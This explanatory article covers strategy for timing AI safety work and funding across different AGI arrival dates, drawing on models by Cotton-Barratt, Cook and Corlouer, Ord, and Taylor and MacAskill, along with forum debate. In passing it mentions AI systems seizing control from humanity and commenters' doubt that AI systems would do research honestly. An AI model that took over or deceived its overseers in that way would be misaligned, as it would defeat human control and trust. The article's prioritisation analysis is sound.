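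Research and influence together determine how prepared the funder is. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. This differs from logarithmic returns, where the first units of work add the most. For each possible arrival date, the model multiplies the probability of that date by the chance of success if AGI arrives then, and discounts the result by 2 percent a year for other catastrophes. It then adds up the results for all dates. A computer uses optimal control, the mathematics of choosing the best course of action over time, to search for the spending plan with the highest total.

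The best average spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's money each year, were roughly:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the AI risk community was spending at most 3 percent a year and concluded that it should spend more. Compared with spending 4 percent every year, the best plan raised the model's measure of success by 39 percent for a problem of medium difficulty with a 2030 median, but by less than 2 percent for a hard problem with a 2050 median.

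Under the model, a funder who thinks AGI will probably come soon should rarely save for a late arrival. Saving can make sense if the chance of success is tiny now but would rise steeply after a few decades of preparation. Conversely, a funder who expects AGI around 2050 should sometimes spend quickly, if research cannot replace influence and the price of influence is rising fast. This reason for acting early is missing from Cotton-Barratt's models, which have no price that rises over time.

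A second version of the model is closer to Ord's question. Here the funder has a stock of people, skills and trust that grows over time, and can use it up on direct work that soon loses its value. With a median AGI arrival date of 2040 or 2050, the best plan uses no more than about 3 percent of the stock a year at first. With a 2030 median, it uses 5 to 10 percent. But the model assumes almost no chance of AGI in the first few years, because its probability curve for arrival dates starts at zero. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that giving those years some weight would raise the initial rate. Cotton-Barratt thought people might neglect the possibility of such early arrival, so the low rates are not much evidence against him.

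### How far to trust the spending rates

Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was its treatment of outside research, especially if AGI arrives late. If universities or AI companies do most of the work, the funder's timing matters much less. The model also assumes that spending cannot delay AGI and that better AI does not speed up safety research. The computer search may miss the best plan. Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each of the roughly 40 inputs, "sometimes no more".

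One reader thought the model's errors were large enough to make its numbers unreliable. One of the errors the reader saw concerned money held back until everyone knows AGI is close. Cook replied that the main results assume no spending at that stage. The reader also pointed out that the model has only one funder, so it leaves out how separate funders react to one another. Cook has since noted that the model doesn't include labour, although much of Ord's case for growth is about people.

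The inputs date from October 2022, when the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus was 2040. The starting budget of $4 billion was a share of the money available to effective altruists. More than half of that money was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. In the model, a smaller budget lowers the best spending rate and an earlier arrival of AGI raises it, so correcting the two inputs would move the result in opposite directions.

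In November 2022, Cook added a simulation that drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges he considered plausible. The best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8 percent a year before then and 6 percent afterwards. He called these results preliminary because he had run few samples. The results still support spending more than 3 percent a year, but give little support to rates like 35 percent unless one is confident that AGI will arrive soon.

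Other models give quite different rates even for similar dates. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a toy model in which a timeline of only one decade leads to spending 5 percent a year for that decade. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, starts from the rule that he would donate equal amounts each year if he knew when AI would make his money useless. If that were equally likely to happen in five or ten years, he would give 15 percent of his starting wealth a year for the first five years and 5 percent a year for the next five. With a median of seven years and a wider spread of dates, he would start at about 20 percent. He does not calculate whether early or late donations do more good, and spreads them out because he is unsure.

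## How has the argument been used in AI safety, and how does it stand in 2026?

People in AI safety have cited Cotton-Barratt's report for a general argument, but there is little evidence that it changed what anybody worked on. In a 2019 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, one participant questioned the idea that people who face both an urgent and a distant danger should put almost all their effort into the urgent one. Someone replied that the report was "the standard cite" for this idea and quoted its passage on diminishing returns. They warned that the quotation was slightly unrepresentative, because the report leaves the question largely open and recommends a portfolio of efforts for different timelines.

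Another comment used "urgent" in the project management sense, where a task is urgent if the time left is barely longer than the time it takes. Coffee that takes 10 minutes and is due in 15 can wait five minutes, but bread due in an hour may require preheating the oven now. By this standard, a later danger can be more urgent than an earlier one if it takes longer to prepare for.

The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Timing of existential risk mitigation* applies the argument to other risks. If climate change does great damage within a decade, the cause will probably be an unforeseen feedback effect rather than the slow build-up of emissions, so the early and late versions of the risk call for different work. The page cites the report for its quantitative models and likewise favours a mixture. Cotton-Barratt (2017) again recommended a portfolio in a talk on AI strategy.

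### The grant and the funders

Cotton-Barratt received a $119,670 grant to take the question further. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, he was to estimate the inputs he had previously collected from a few colleagues. He planned to measure nearsightedness by checking how well people in the past had predicted what would help with a coming challenge. He would then combine the results with expert opinion, assign probabilities to different dates and kinds of AI, and advise researchers and policymakers.

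Kumar reported that by September 2016 he had informal models of the inputs likely to be crucial. He also wanted to separate scenarios in which one group with advanced AI gains a decisive advantage from those in which nobody does. His colleague Max Dalton had built a model of how money and people turn into progress on a safety problem. The model worked better for technical research than for strategy.

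Kumar's article warned that researchers might spend years making deep neural networks safe, only for human-level AI to use an entirely different design. The leading systems of 2026 are still deep neural networks, though of a type that nobody had invented in 2016. Some of that early work has therefore stayed relevant longer than the warning suggested.

No funder or career adviser is known to have changed its allocations because of the report. Open Philanthropy cites Cotton-Barratt for logarithmic returns, but it cites his work on problems of unknown difficulty rather than this report. The foundation does seem to have acted on a version of the general argument, however. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked readers to challenge his view that the foundation had let two mistaken beliefs control its funding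 before 2022: that human-level AI was probably 30 years away and that the chance of ruin was below 10 percent.

One commenter conceded in reply that these were roughly the foundation's beliefs around 2020, but said they had made little difference to its technical grants, because people nearly always want to act on shorter timelines, where scenarios are easier to influence. Another commenter thought that most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. In 2016, its head, Holden Karnofsky, had written that he prioritised AI so highly partly because he saw more than a 10 percent chance of human-level AI before 2036. These are mostly recollections by people sympathetic to the foundation, and none of them mentions Cotton-Barratt's report.

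80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organisation, also plans around several timelines. In an interview recorded in May, its co-founder Ben Todd weighs a person's career stage against the urgency of the risks. Qureshi's summary lists three scenarios for when AI outperforms people at most tasks, ranging from a couple of years to a few decades away. This resembles Cotton-Barratt's approach, but many people now reason this way, so Todd may have got the idea elsewhere.

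### The 2015 models with present-day probabilities

The AI-soon window closes in 2035, so only nine of its 20 years remain. Forecast timelines have also shortened. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord notes that the average forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years. By transformative AI, he means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. In a later interview with Wiblin, he gave the same median and said he couldn't rule out such AI within nine months.

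Ord also gives a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years. Interpolating between his figures suggests about a 37 percent chance by 2035 and a 43 percent chance over the following 50 years, which makes AI-soon roughly 0.9 times as likely as AI-later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI sooner. Ord reports that Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 63 percent chance before the next US presidential term ends in January 2033. That makes AI-soon at least 1.7 times as likely as AI-later, and 1.7 was the highest of the eight estimates in 2015.

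A ratio of 1 is therefore a reasonable illustration. If the other medians stay as they were, Cotton-Barratt's models give:

- Direct-value model: 1 × 1.5 × 10 = 15
- Growth model: 1 × 3 = 3

Both models now favour AI-soon, though they disagreed in 2015. But the other medians have surely changed too. The growth result of 3 depends on people having done three times as much work on AI-later as on AI-soon. If they have now done twice as much on AI-soon as on AI-later, the result falls to 0.5 and favours AI-later. The direct-value result is harder to reverse. With the same relevance ratio of 1.5, people would have to do less than two thirds as much total work on AI-later as on AI-soon, even though they would have more time for it.

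### Does early AI still offer more leverage?

The 2026 debate mostly concerns leverage, the expected impact of work if a given timeline turns out to be correct. Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill estimated it in a rough research note that Forethought published in January, after Cotton-Barratt had commented on a draft. They compared three dates by which AI might do all the work of AI research and development.

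If this happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely be responsible. Progress would then be fast, leaving little time to train new researchers or put AI systems to work on safety. By 2035, governments and businesses would have had years to get used to AI, and China might be ahead. By 2045, the US and China would be about equally likely to lead, and Taylor and MacAskill expect progress to be slower once AI research is automated, partly because AI can probably automate software improvements before chip production, which takes longer to expand.

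They then separate two goals. People can reduce the chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, or they can improve the future that follows if no takeover happens. The value of each kind of work is a product:

- Preventing takeover: reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover
- Improving the future: increase in that value × probability of avoiding a takeover

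Cotton-Barratt's models have no term for the value of the future, so a catastrophe averted early counts the same as one averted late. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated that value by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on there being no takeover and on the conditions in the rows above it.

| Condition (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not control nearly everything | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
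| No other great catastrophe | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
| Value of the future (best possible = 1) | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor's first figure shows how such numbers are calculated. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage and China 10 percent. She puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at 22 percent if the United States gains the advantage and about 50 percent if China does. The combined risk is about 24 percent, which leaves a 76 percent chance of avoiding that outcome. By 2045, the risk if the United States gains the advantage has fallen to 7 percent, but China's chance of gaining it has risen to 50 percent. Both authors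 therefore value the middle date most.

Taylor estimates that the future is worth 29 percent more if AI arrives in 2035 than in 2027, and MacAskill estimates 54 percent more. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage the larger reduction. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before there are enough people and projects, so funders would do better to concentrate on dates closer to 2035.

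For people who want to improve the future, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour later dates, such as 2045. They expect humanity to have a better chance of avoiding a takeover by then, and are unsure whether the opportunities for improvement will be better or worse.

These estimates are fragile. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note, and one author values a future that begins in 2027 nearly five times as highly as the other does. They wrote that a slightly different model, or even estimates made on another day, could have put the 2027 case first. But the differences between dates are small next to Cotton-Barratt's tenfold difference in total work. Two of the three dates also fall within his AI-soon window, so much of the disagreement is now between dates he would count as soon.

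### Should safety workers plan for longer projects?

Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to do more to prepare for early AI. He thinks people who already work on AI safety are hedging strongly against early AI, and may even be betting that it will come soon, though he isn't sure because nobody has a full picture of their work. He thinks they probably underrate projects that take five or more years to produce results.

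Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect. He forecasts a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have had. He guesses that if a person's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

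He acknowledges that direct work may also be worth more now because fewer people are doing it. Suppose a direct project is worth 5 units if AI arrives within five years and 1 unit otherwise, while a book is worth nothing in the first case. Using Ord's probabilities, the direct project has an expected value of 1.8 units, so the book is the better choice only if it is worth more than 2.25 units when AI arrives later. That seems achievable, since Ord observes that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best.

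One reply to Ord agreed that timelines are uncertain but argued that most people should still focus on short ones. The commenter gave a 50 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. If that is the relevant deadline, the direct project is worth 3 units on average, and to beat it the book must be worth more than 6 units if the deadline comes later. Much of the disagreement about long projects could therefore come from different forecasts alone.

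The reply also gave reasons that don't depend on the forecast: nearsightedness, the carry-over of early work to later AI, and the commenter's claim that early AI is more dangerous, which gives most work more leverage. Of the counterarguments, the commenter was most sympathetic to MacAskill and Taylor's, that much of the work should aim at a better future and has more leverage on longer timelines.

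Another reader disputed Ord's claim that the field is already hedging. This reader thought there was too much research on alignment (giving AI systems the goals people intend) and too little work on delaying advanced AI. The less time there is, the less likely alignment research is to succeed. Researchers working on other problems, such as how to govern a world with advanced AI, often assume there will be decades to use the results. If this reader is right, the field could have many people who expect advanced AI soon, but too few doing work that would help if it came soon.

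A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum listed reasons to prepare for AI arriving early and reasons to prepare for it arriving late. One reason to focus on early AI is option value, since switching from early AI to late AI is easier than the reverse. A commenter went further and suggested doing short-timeline work now and long-timeline work later, if there is still time. But the post also mentions serial dependencies, which Ord had called serial depth. Building a movement and negotiating certain international agreements can't be rushed at the end, so some preparation for late AI has to start now.

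The post also suggests that a person's view of the overall danger can affect which AI timeline they prepare for. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the risk to come from unusually early AI, and so concentrate on that case. Someone who thinks it is very likely may see a real chance of success only if AI comes late, and prepare for that instead.

### Students, organisations and doctorates

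The value of field-building depends mainly on how long a new person takes to become useful. Forethought's note rates outreach to school and university students much lower if AI automates its own research by 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. The same applies to supporting candidates for junior political offices, who need years to reach influential ones, and to building up AI safety research in China.

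Growth adds to the difference. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, according to the note. If existing members drive the growth and these rates continue, one extra member in 2026 becomes barely more than one by the end of 2027, about 2 to 7 by 2035, and 6 to 69 by 2045. The upper figures are optimistic, since movements level off or break up, as Ord warned in 2014.

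On Ord's forecast, a five-year doctorate begun in 2026 has about an 80 percent chance of ending before transformative AI arrives, but the student also needs time to use the training. Some of the value comes earlier if the doctoral research is itself direct work. An experienced engineer or policy adviser who can contribute within months gives up more by spending five years on a degree. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum therefore suggests that people already in AI companies and important government roles concentrate on very short timelines, while school students concentrate on longer ones, even if they all agree about the probabilities.

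Founding an organisation can also produce results after a long delay. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people had joined by 2026. Ord also recalls meeting Allan Dafoe when Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which had hundreds of practitioners ten years later. Ord chose to mention these successes, so they show what long projects can achieve but not how often they succeed.

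In January 2026, Toby Tremlett drew the Effective Altruism Forum's attention back to Ord's 2014 essay and asked whether people had divided their effort well since then. He polled users on whether, over the past decade, "we should have invested more in community growth at the expense of research". One respondent hesitated to question what had been "a pretty marked success", but thought that the community still lacked the talent and power to tackle big problems, and that good growth efforts had lost people and money several times. Another suggested the School for Moral Ambition, which had interested Harvard students in careers with a social purpose, as a model for growth. We can't tell from a few comments what more recruitment would have achieved, and more recruits might have done little good without research to join.

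### Research that AI systems might finish

Even research that would take people decades could be useful if AI comes soon. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 LessWrong post, argues that capable AI systems could take over unfinished work. People could direct these systems better if researchers had already clarified the questions. The post's examples include decision theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goal-directed systems are and how they reason.

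One commenter objected that AI companies will control most of the computing power and may ignore research that their leaders don't respect. This commenter argued that researchers should therefore make their plans credible to those leaders, and leave engineering-heavy projects until AI has made engineering easier. Another answered that outside researchers can already use nearly the best models for their own projects, as long as at least one leading company keeps selling access. A third accepted that a half-finished theory is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. This commenter added that the research takes time away from work on existing systems, and that a mistaken theory might send the AI systems in the wrong direction. Others doubted that people could trust the AI systems to do the research honestly.

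If AI systems take over much of the research, the comparison in the direct-value model also changes. Suppose people would do 100 researcher-years of work if AI comes soon and 1,000 if it comes later, and AI systems would add 10,000 in either case before anybody needs a solution. The totals are then 10,100 and 11,000, so an extra year of human work is worth only about 1.1 times as much in the early case as in the later one, rather than ten times. But Taylor and MacAskill expect that if AI comes later, progress will be slower and people will be able to use AI systems safely for longer. If those systems add almost nothing in the early case and 10,000 researcher-years in the later one, the ratio rises to about 110.
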